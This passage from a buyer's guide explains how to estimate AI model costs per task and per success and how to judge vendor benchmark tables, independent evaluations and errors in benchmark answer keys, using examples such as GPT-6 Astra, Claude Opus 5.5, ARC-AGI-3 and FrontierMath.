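You can avoid paying for unnecessary effort by starting at the lowest setting and retrying at the highest only if the result fails a check. Suppose a low-effort attempt costs L and succeeds with probability s, and a top-effort attempt costs T. The average bill is L + (1 − s) × T, which is less than T whenever s is greater than L/T. For GPT-5.6 Sol, L is $0.27 and T is $1.24, so starting low saves money if it works more than 22% of the time. This assumes that the check is free and that retries cost no more than other top-effort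 attempts. Tasks that fail are often harder, so the real threshold is probably higher.

When Sun and colleagues tested this policy, it solved at least as many tasks as constant top effort for every model and benchmark. The median saving was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA Diamond and 16% on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, costs fell for four models and rose for the other four. The comparison somewhat favors the policy, because it allows a second attempt at a failed task while constant top effort gets only one. The policy also requires a reliable automatic check, such as a set of software tests, which many kinds of work lack.

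### Long agent runs and caching

An agent's input bill grows faster than its number of steps, because each call resends the history of the earlier ones. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each step. Over n calls, the total input is:

10,000 × n + 2,000 × n × (n − 1) / 2

This comes to 360,000 tokens for 15 calls and 1,170,000 for 30, more than three times as much. GPT-5.6 Sol's input charges on SWE-Bench Pro rose similarly, by a factor of 3.5, when the number of calls nearly doubled.

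Caching removes much of this cost. At GPT-6 Sol's standard price of $2 per million tokens, the input for the 30-call run costs $2.34. But only 68,000 of the 1,170,000 tokens are new. If the agent's software caches each new token once, at $2.50 per million, and rereads the rest at $0.20 per million, the input costs $0.39.

The discount can also change how models compare on price. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-6 Sol. But Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that storing a million tokens in Opus's cache costs $5 and reading them costs $0.20, the same reading price as Sol's. The same 30-call input would cost $0.56 on Opus, 44% more than on Sol instead of 100% more.

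Developers sometimes try to save money by shortening the history an agent resends, but this can raise the cost instead. *Think or Remember* (2026) tested deleting a model's earlier reasoning from that history. On ScienceWorld, a simulation in which agents carry out simple science tasks, three of the four Qwen3 models cost 1.7 to 1.9 times as much after the deletion, with no clear change in success. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several articles, deletion may have lowered the cost by 8% to 30%, but the share of fully correct answers fell by 9 to 23 percentage points. The overall effect on cost also depended on the price list, with deletion costing more when the vendor cached the model's own output and less when there was no caching.

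Shorter instructions may not help much either. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a program automatically trimmed the written instructions that agents load for a type of job. Over 40 tasks, the average cost changed by less than a tenth of a cent. Switching to a larger model changed the cost much more. The larger model cost 3.5 to 4.1 cents per task, but the same tokens would have cost only about 0.7 cents at the smaller model's price, so the difference came from the list price rather than the token count.

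Tools add to the bill in two ways. Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or a list of error messages, becomes input for the next call and stays in the history. Vendors may also charge for the tool itself, such as a fee per web search. A full cost formula for an agent run therefore has separate terms for new input, stored input, cached input, output and tool fees.

### Tokenizers

Each model uses a program called a tokenizer to split text into tokens, and a new model's tokenizer may split the same document into more tokens than the old one did. If a vendor lowers its price per token by 20% but the new tokenizer produces 25% more tokens, the customer pays the same as before (0.80 × 1.25 = 1). The increase may be larger for some languages or for computer code. To check, a buyer can send the same few documents to both models and compare the input token counts that the vendors report with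 each response.

### Plotting score against spending

After working out the cost per task, the buyer still has to weigh it against quality. The clearest way is to plot cost per task on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. Each effort setting gets its own point because it has its own cost and score. A line joining one model's points shows how much the score changes with each extra dollar spent.

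For a given budget on the horizontal axis, the best model is the one with the highest line at that point. If the job requires a certain score, the cheapest model is the one whose line reaches that score furthest to the left. Comparing one model at low effort with another at maximum mostly measures the difference between the settings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.26 per task at low effort, and the company measured $1.99 at max.

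A model or setting can be ruled out if another scores at least as high and costs less. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, which Artificial Analysis draws as a line on its charts. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) shows that for every effort setting of Terra, OpenAI's middle model, some setting of Sol or Luna either scored higher at no extra cost or scored the same for less, so on these tests there was no reason to choose Terra as a compromise.

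The next table shows five models on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, all at maximum effort. The cost per task is an average that includes input, caching, thinking and answers. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input / output price | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 20 | 47 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 | 48 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 | 52 | $0.72 |
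| GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 | 53 | $3.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 | 58 | $5.98 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scores higher and costs less than the two older Sol models, so neither of them is on the frontier. Astra is on the frontier among these five models, but it scores only one point higher than GPT-6.1 Sol and costs $2.54 more per task. With a score gap that small, a buyer would want evidence that Astra does better on their own kind of work.

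The table also shows that a price cut can lower the cost per task by almost the same percentage. GPT-6 Sol's list prices were 50% below its predecessor's, and its tasks cost 47% less. GPT-6.1 Sol then cut the cost per task by another 31%, even though Artificial Analysis found that it used 10% to 30% more output tokens, at the same price per token. The saving must therefore have come from lower input costs, due to cheaper cached tokens and probably shorter runs.

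### Cost per success

Cost per task counts an attempt that fails the same as one that succeeds. What most buyers want to know is how much they have to spend to get one acceptable result. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, the first attempt always takes place, a second is needed with probability 1 − s, a third with probability (1 − s)², and so on. These add up to an average of 1/s attempts. Each one costs money to run and money to check, so:

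cost per success = (attempt cost + checking cost) / success rate

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.40 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while an expensive one costs $1.20 and succeeds 85% of the time.

| Cost of checking an attempt | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.67 | $1.41 |
| $1.52 | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| $5.00 | $9.00 | $7.29 |

The cheap model costs less than half as much per success if you count only tokens. If a person spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the expensive model is cheaper, because fewer of its attempts fail. The two models cost the same per success when each check costs $1.52, which buys only a few minutes of most people's time. A buyer who looks only at the API bill will often pick too weak a model for work that people have to check.

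Moon gives real figures for the 30 problems of AIME 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra cost 2.3 cents per call and solved 28 problems, or 2.5 cents per correct answer. Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each. If checking an answer cost more than about $2.70, Fable would be cheaper overall. However, 30 problems are too few to establish that Fable is more accurate. The 95% interval for the success rate is 78% to 99% for Terra and 88% to 100% for Fable. Buyers need a success rate measured on more tasks, and on their own work.

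The cost per attempt has to be an average over all attempts, including failures. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which coding agents' failed attempts cost more than their successful ones. A few very long runs can also raise the average a lot. In Moon's test, Fable's median call cost 10 cents, but its most expensive cost $1.99. A budget based on the median call would have covered about half of Fable's actual cost.

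The formula assumes that retries are independent, so that a task which has failed once is as likely to succeed next time as any other. Real failures tend to cluster on hard tasks. In the extreme case, the cheap model would solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and never solve the other 40, however often anyone retried them. If a person has to finish whatever the model fails at, a better formula is:

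cost per finished task = attempt cost + checking cost + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing it by hand

If checking an attempt costs $5 and doing the job by hand costs $50, the cheap model costs $25.40 per finished task and the expensive one costs $13.70. The gap is much wider than in the retry formula because each failure adds $50 instead of the cost of another attempt and check.

Both formulas also assume that someone checks every attempt and catches every mistake. If some errors are missed, the calculation has to include their cost, which for a contract or a medical record could be far more than the rest of the bill.

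The API bill also leaves out the time users spend waiting. Sun and colleagues valued that time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour and found that it made up over 80% of the total cost of GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench. Compared with always using xhigh effort, starting at low effort and retrying when necessary cut the API bill by 4.8% and the total cost by 19.5%. These figures assume that users do nothing else until the model finishes. Someone who does other work in the meantime loses much less, and an overnight job may keep nobody waiting.

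### GPT-6 Sol against Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI's 9% figure for Sol's cost per task came from a comparison with the older Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its new model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Since list prices fell by only 20%, Opus 5.5 would have to use about a quarter fewer tokens to reach that figure. The reduction in tokens could be somewhat smaller where cheaper caching helps.

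Artificial Analysis' measurements compare the two new models with each other, which neither claim does. GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05 per task at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis, while its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists $5.98 for Opus. Opus cost 5.7 times as much, although none of its token prices was more than double Sol's, so it must have used at least 2.8 times as many tokens, weighted by price. The whole evaluation of Opus cost $8,708, including about $5,200 for 260 million output tokens.

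Opus also cost three times as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two had the same list prices for input and output.

But Opus scored 58 in these measurements and GPT-6 Sol scored 48, so they don't compare costs at equal scores. The best evidence for that comparison is on Sol's replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that no other model matched GPT-6.1 Sol's score for less money at any of its effort settings. A customer who needs a score of 52 or below on this index therefore has no reason to pay for Opus. One who needs a higher score has to weigh Opus's six extra points against a cost per task 8.3 times as high.

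The gap can be smaller for long requests. Aleinikov (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*, calculates that the price difference shrinks to about 6% for requests of more than 272,000 input tokens, because OpenAI's surcharge doubles Sol's input price to $4, the same as Opus's. This compares only token prices, so Opus will still cost considerably more if it also uses more tokens on such requests.

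On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index with several new tests, and the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus fell from six points to three, though neither model had changed. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and Opus 59. The new Sol also matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Dollar figures from version 4.3.2 can't be compared with those from version 5, because the tasks are different.

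An index score isn't a success rate, so a buyer can't divide these costs by the scores to get a cost per success. But the formula can show how expensive checking would have to be before Opus cost less per success. Suppose a firm ran both September models on its own work at the measured costs and found that GPT-6 Sol succeeded 48% of the time and Opus 58%. Sol would be cheaper per success until each attempt cost about $22.60 to check, which is 40 minutes of work at the average American wage. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would reach that cost in less than five minutes.

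## Reading a vendor's results table and finding independent runs

A low cost per task is useful only if the score beside it is sound, so a buyer should read the vendor's results table closely before relying on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship, compares Astra with five other models in 40 rows of results, with 17 footnotes. This section explains what to look for in such a table and describes what OpenAI's contains.

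| What to check | OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | GPT-5.6 Sol as sold through the API; the version in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly |
| Reasoning effort | Best score at any effort level; the level itself is missing |
| Harness and tools | Footnotes describe changes for some tests |
| Number of attempts | Missing from the table |
| Who ran the test | Mostly OpenAI for its own models; a mixture for rivals |
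| Missing rivals | No score for Claude Fable 5.1 in 23 rows, or for Gemini 3.8 Flash in 32 |
| Missing benchmarks | No GDPval, OpenAI's own test of office and other paid work |
| Error margins | None |

### Version, effort and attempts

The name at the top of a column may not match the product on sale. For two tests, OpenAI took its Claude Fable scores from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. On a health test, it used Claude Opus 5's answers whenever Fable 5.1 refused to respond. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, came from a version without production safeguards. The version customers got at launch refuses the more advanced security tasks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build.

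OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort levels, so a buyer who uses a lower level should expect lower scores. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 points on its Intelligence Index at max effort, 55 at xhigh and high, 52 at medium and 43 at low.

Picking the best of several results also inflates the score a little, since part of the difference between runs is luck. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If a model is equally good at five effort levels and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

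The number of attempts can matter much more. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would show a lead of 43 points instead of 32. If each of Sol's retries had been as likely to succeed as its first attempt, it would have reached 96% within four attempts, so its failures must cluster on hard tasks. Averaging the results of several runs, by contrast, reduces noise without raising the expected score.

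### Blank cells and small leads

At least one blank cell in OpenAI's table hides a rival's higher score. The table gives Astra 67.0 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index but has no score for Fable 5.1, which led that index with 70, according to TNW. Other blanks have an ordinary explanation. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three science tests because those models refuse most of the questions. It also printed several rows that Astra lost, including Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, where Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Thirteen of the 40 rows have no score for another company's model, so they can at most show progress over OpenAI's previous model.

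Missing benchmarks are harder to notice than blank cells, so it helps to compare the new table with the vendor's last one. In October, EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for Astra. On Artificial Analysis's own adaptation of that test, Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a 45-point deficit means winning about 44% of them. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early.

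When a vendor gives no error margins, you can estimate the minimum from the number of questions. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. At a score of 96%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which makes the 95% margin nearly 3 points either way. Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenAI's table is 0.7 points, which is one or two questions.

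You can sometimes work out how many questions a test has from the scores. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, OpenAI's table lists 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Opus 5. These percentages match 40, 36 and 30 right answers out of 41, so Astra's ten-point lead over Fable is probably four questions.

OpenAI also changed some of its figures after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered metrics. Fable's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. One change helped the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on a set of recent ExploitBench tasks rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI blamed the lower figure on the test's limit of 300 turns. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests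 under new conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. The edits could be benchmaxxing or routine revisions, and a buyer who relies on a vendor's table should save a dated copy.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The footnote with the largest effect concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and is scored on whether it finishes and how few actions it takes. People can solve all the games. OpenAI's table lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models ran in different harnesses.

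ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and between requests the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness enables two features of OpenAI's API. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long conversation so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra both ways at every effort level. The table rounds the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

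| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher at the "none" setting than it did at max effort without the adapter, and it cost less. Older models gain too, and in July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6. The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is therefore 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

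In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that it used a provider adapter. Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 79% in that harness. OpenAI can therefore truthfully advertise a perfect score even though Anthropic's model leads by almost nine points when both use the Standard harness.

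There is a good argument for the adapted setup. Its features are documented and open to any developer, so it resembles what customers can build. OpenAI says the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. If a harness discards a model's reasoning after every move, its scores may give a buyer little idea of how an agent that keeps its reasoning will perform.

But nobody had tested Fable 5.2 with an equivalent adapter, so the 100% isn't evidence that OpenAI's model is better than Anthropic's. A different harness can also raise other Claude models' scores. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in the standard setup, cleared every level in a harness Nvidia built. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels, and uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The adapted score is closer to what buyers will get if their software uses OpenAI's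 API with both features on, while the standard score is closer if it sends the same plain requests to every vendor.

### How the test setup moves a score

Changing the setup changes scores on most agent tests, though usually by less than on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's account of why benchmarking is hard gives several examples, mostly from 2025 models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures the effect of the computers that run the test.

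| What changed | Test and model | Largest difference in score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | 11 points | Epoch AI |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | 15 points | Epoch AI |
| Type of API | tau-bench, a MiniMax model | 23 points | MiniMax |
| Computing resources, from strict limits to none | Terminal-Bench 2.0, a Claude model | 6 points | Anthropic |
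| Memory, up to five times the baseline | SWE-bench, a Claude model | 1.5 points | Anthropic |

A vendor's score on a simple question-and-answer test is easier to trust than its score on an agent test, because it depends less on the test setup. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one open model on GPQA Diamond, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has so few questions that the differences weren't statistically significant. Epoch AI also found that vendors' own GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs.

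A vendor's own harness doesn't always give its model the highest score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Snorkel AI lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 65.8% in Google's own command-line tool and at 73.9% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's neutral harness. Each score's margin of error is below 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two harnesses gave almost the same result.

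Anthropic investigated computing resources because its Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Its system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. Anthropic then ran the same model and tasks under six resource limits. Tripling the strictest limit cut crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further added almost 4 points to the score, though crashes fell by only 1.6 percentage points, because the model could now use methods that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software packages. Higher limits therefore favour models that work this way over models that write leaner code.

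Time limits can have a similar effect. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, probably because the API slows down when traffic is heavy, though they didn't measure this formally. They advise being sceptical of any lead below 3 points unless both models ran under the same documented conditions. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts than version 3.0.

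Scores for open-weight models have another source of error, because many companies host these models and the host can affect the result. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts and found that some returned empty or truncated answers, or rejected requests when they were busy. On Amazon Bedrock, one model got the same score at all three effort levels because the effort setting never reached the model. Hosts did worse with new models than with established ones, so a launch-week test of an open model may understate its ability. Because results vary by host, a buyer should test the host they plan to use.

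### Finding independent runs

The best places to look for independent results are the benchmark's own leaderboard, Epoch AI's benchmarking hub and the model's page on Artificial Analysis, though some of the numbers there come from vendors. Epoch AI runs some tests itself, with the same documented settings for every model, and takes other results from leaderboards and primary sources. Epoch AI says its overall index also uses developers' own reports for a set of older benchmarks. A fair comparison with the vendor's result requires the same benchmark version, model version and effort level.

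For GPT-6 Astra, three rows of OpenAI's table have a counterpart in Artificial Analysis' tests:

| Benchmark | Astra / GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Astra / GPT-5.6 Sol, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% / 37.3% | 59% / 40% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% / 18.1% | 69% / 60% |
| DeepSWE | 74.1% / 72.7% | 68% / 72% |

Independent runs support the Terminal-Bench result. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark a second time inside OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and got 56% and 37%. Astra led by about 20 points in all three measurements.

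The two sets of AutomationBench scores differ so much that they are effectively results from different tests. Artificial Analysis wrote its own implementation of the benchmark. Astra leads by 23 points in one set and 9 in the other, so "more than twice as good at office workflows" would be a poor summary.

The most useful warning comes from DeepSWE, a coding test on which OpenAI scored Astra slightly ahead of its predecessor and Artificial Analysis scored it 4 points behind. Neither gap is large enough to show which model is better, and OpenAI's DeepSWE result alone doesn't give a customer who already uses Sol for coding a good reason to upgrade.

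Leaderboards that print margins make this judgement easier. On Snorkel AI's page for Terminal-Bench 2.0, the top entry scored 84.7% ± 2.1 and the fourth 82.2% ± 2.2. To get the margin on the difference between two separate results, square their margins, add them and take the square root. Here that is √(2.1² + 2.2²), or 3.0 points, so the 2.5-point gap between these two entries is within the margin. The tenth entry, at 77.3%, is clearly behind the first.

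### When the evaluators disagree

On launch day, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, it scored 53, six points above Sol and level with Fable. The models had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had released versions 4.2 and 4.3 of the index in the meantime.

Version 4.2 added harder tasks and more private test sets, which Artificial Analysis said would prevent gaming. In version 4.3, it replaced a banking-support test with AutomationBench and moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to TNW, Astra had done worse than its predecessor on the banking-support test and came first on both new tests. Nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis made the change to help OpenAI. Both sets of tests are defensible, and whether Astra trails or ties Fable depends on which kinds of work the index includes.

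Epoch AI's overall index ranks the models in yet another order. In the October issue of its newsletter, Mantell and Stewart reported 169 points each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 each for Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis had Opus five points ahead of Astra at about that time. The two scales aren't comparable, so a buyer can only compare the order of the models and judge the size of each gap on its own scale.

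On Epoch AI's scale, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Astra's three-point lead over Fable equals about two and a half months of progress. Epoch AI also publishes 90% intervals for its scores, such as 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the newest scores are about as uncertain, a one-point gap doesn't show which model is better, and a three-point gap is borderline evidence. Older scores can change because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results.

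Models that tie on the overall index can also have opposite strengths. Epoch AI has separate indices for mathematics and software. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores would predict, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. OpenAI's launch table fits the pattern for Opus 5, an older model than the one that tied with Astra. Astra led Opus 5 by 24 points on FrontierMath's hardest tier, but the two were within half a point of each other on two coding tests, DeepSWE and the main part of FrontierCode.

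When two indices disagree, the buyer should first check that both tested the same model at the same effort setting, then compare results on the tests closest to the job rather than the totals. An engineering firm choosing between Astra and Opus would learn more from the mathematics index than from either total, and a software company would learn more from the coding tests. If the relevant results still disagree, the models are probably close enough that the buyer can decide on price or by running a private trial.

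### Who pays the evaluators

None of these evaluators is completely independent of the companies it tests. Artificial Analysis sells data and private benchmarking, and its customers include AI companies. Epoch AI is a nonprofit funded largely by grants, but it also does commissioned work. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the benchmark behind one of the most impressive numbers in Astra's launch table. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, paid for some of the usage in Epoch AI's comparison of hosts. Epoch AI disclosed this and kept editorial control. ARC Prize is a nonprofit with private donors.

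Vendors also decide who can test a model before its release. OpenAI's announcement of Astra included a score from Artificial Analysis and quotations from staff at ARC Prize and Epoch AI, so all three had evidently seen the model or its results in advance. Early access gives buyers independent numbers on release day. It also gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with the vendor, although that didn't stop ARC Prize from publishing the 62.7% or Artificial Analysis from reporting no overall gain.

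### Checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos

Buyers can check some claims even when they can't use the model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, gave it only to selected organisations, and said it was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each claim separately.

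The claim about exploiting vulnerabilities held up. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. The sceptics' mistake was understandable, because some published scores belonged to an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and several tests were too easy to reveal a difference between the two models.

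Epoch AI calculated this index independently, but many of the scores in it came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a separate check. The institute, a British government body, ran its own tests of the model and found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence for the other claim was striking but hard to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.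 Other users reported few false alarms, which would save human reviewers a lot of time.

Epoch AI therefore did not determine how much better Mythos was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. That would require a trial in which Mythos and an older model searched the same software on the same budget. Epoch AI found no public benchmark of this skill that was still hard enough to separate the best models.

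## Checking that the benchmark itself is sound

An independent run with a documented harness can still mislead a buyer if the benchmark is faulty. The answer key may contain errors, the questions may have been in the model's training data, or the test may be too easy to distinguish good models from each other. Few buyers have time to re-mark hundreds of questions, but researchers have published audits of many of the best-known tests.

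### Wrong answers in the key

The harder a question is, the fewer people can check its answer. FrontierMath is an extreme case, because a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but many problems still contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's web page, carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and in June Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The counts below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

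| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in the second version | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems are public, which leaves 41 for scoring. The percentages in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra also imply a total of 41.

GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from 35% to 73% after the fixes, while the ranking of the models barely changed. These scores correspond to 17 of 48 private problems solved before the fixes and 30 of 41 after. Even if GPT-5.5 had received no credit for any of the 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have reached only 71%, so a little of the rise probably came from chance differences between runs. Anyone who relied on the old score would have thought the model could solve only about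 a third of these problems.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key tend not to change the rankings, because every model loses points on the same questions. Suppose one model can solve 90 out of 100 questions and another can solve 80. If ten randomly chosen answers in the key are wrong, the models will score about 81 and 72, so the better one still ranks first.

When models' scores are close, a few bad questions can change their ranking. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which most recent models get close to full marks. According to Stanford AI Lab, 88 of its questions were ambiguous, had the wrong answer in the key, or had grading problems. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before researchers revised the questions and second from the top afterwards.

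One easy way to look for wrong answer keys is to find questions where many models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic subjects, in a preprint dated 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the results. Yue and Vance gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer, which differed from the key. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found 34 of these keys to be wrong. Yue and Vance found errors in another 29 and could not settle the last six. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 settled cases.

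One question asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone in the US buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key listed both as falling. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Correcting these 63 keys can't change the ranking of the twelve models, since all of them gave the same answers. Each model would gain 61 questions, or 1.1 percentage points. Only errors on questions where the models disagree can affect a ranking, and a search for unanimous answers can't find those. The search flagged only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected in the set.

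Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models make similar mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a set of questions about images. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions to break any link between the models' answers. Unanimity is least reliable on hard questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight answers to a question agreed on 29% of MedXpertQA, a very difficult medical test, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. A disagreement with the key is therefore a reason for an expert to check the question, but the expert may well side with the key.

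*From Small to Large* (2026), a November audit of medical questions, also covered ones on which the models differed. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys for 612 questions without seeing any model's answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection.

| Questions | Number audited | Keys that both reviewers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |
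| All twelve models miss | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| All twelve models solve (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Removing the 125 rejected questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between two DeepSeek models. As in the FrontierMath audit, the errors affected the scores much more than the ranking. Clinicians have not yet checked the rejected answer keys, so the count of 125 could change.

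### Contamination

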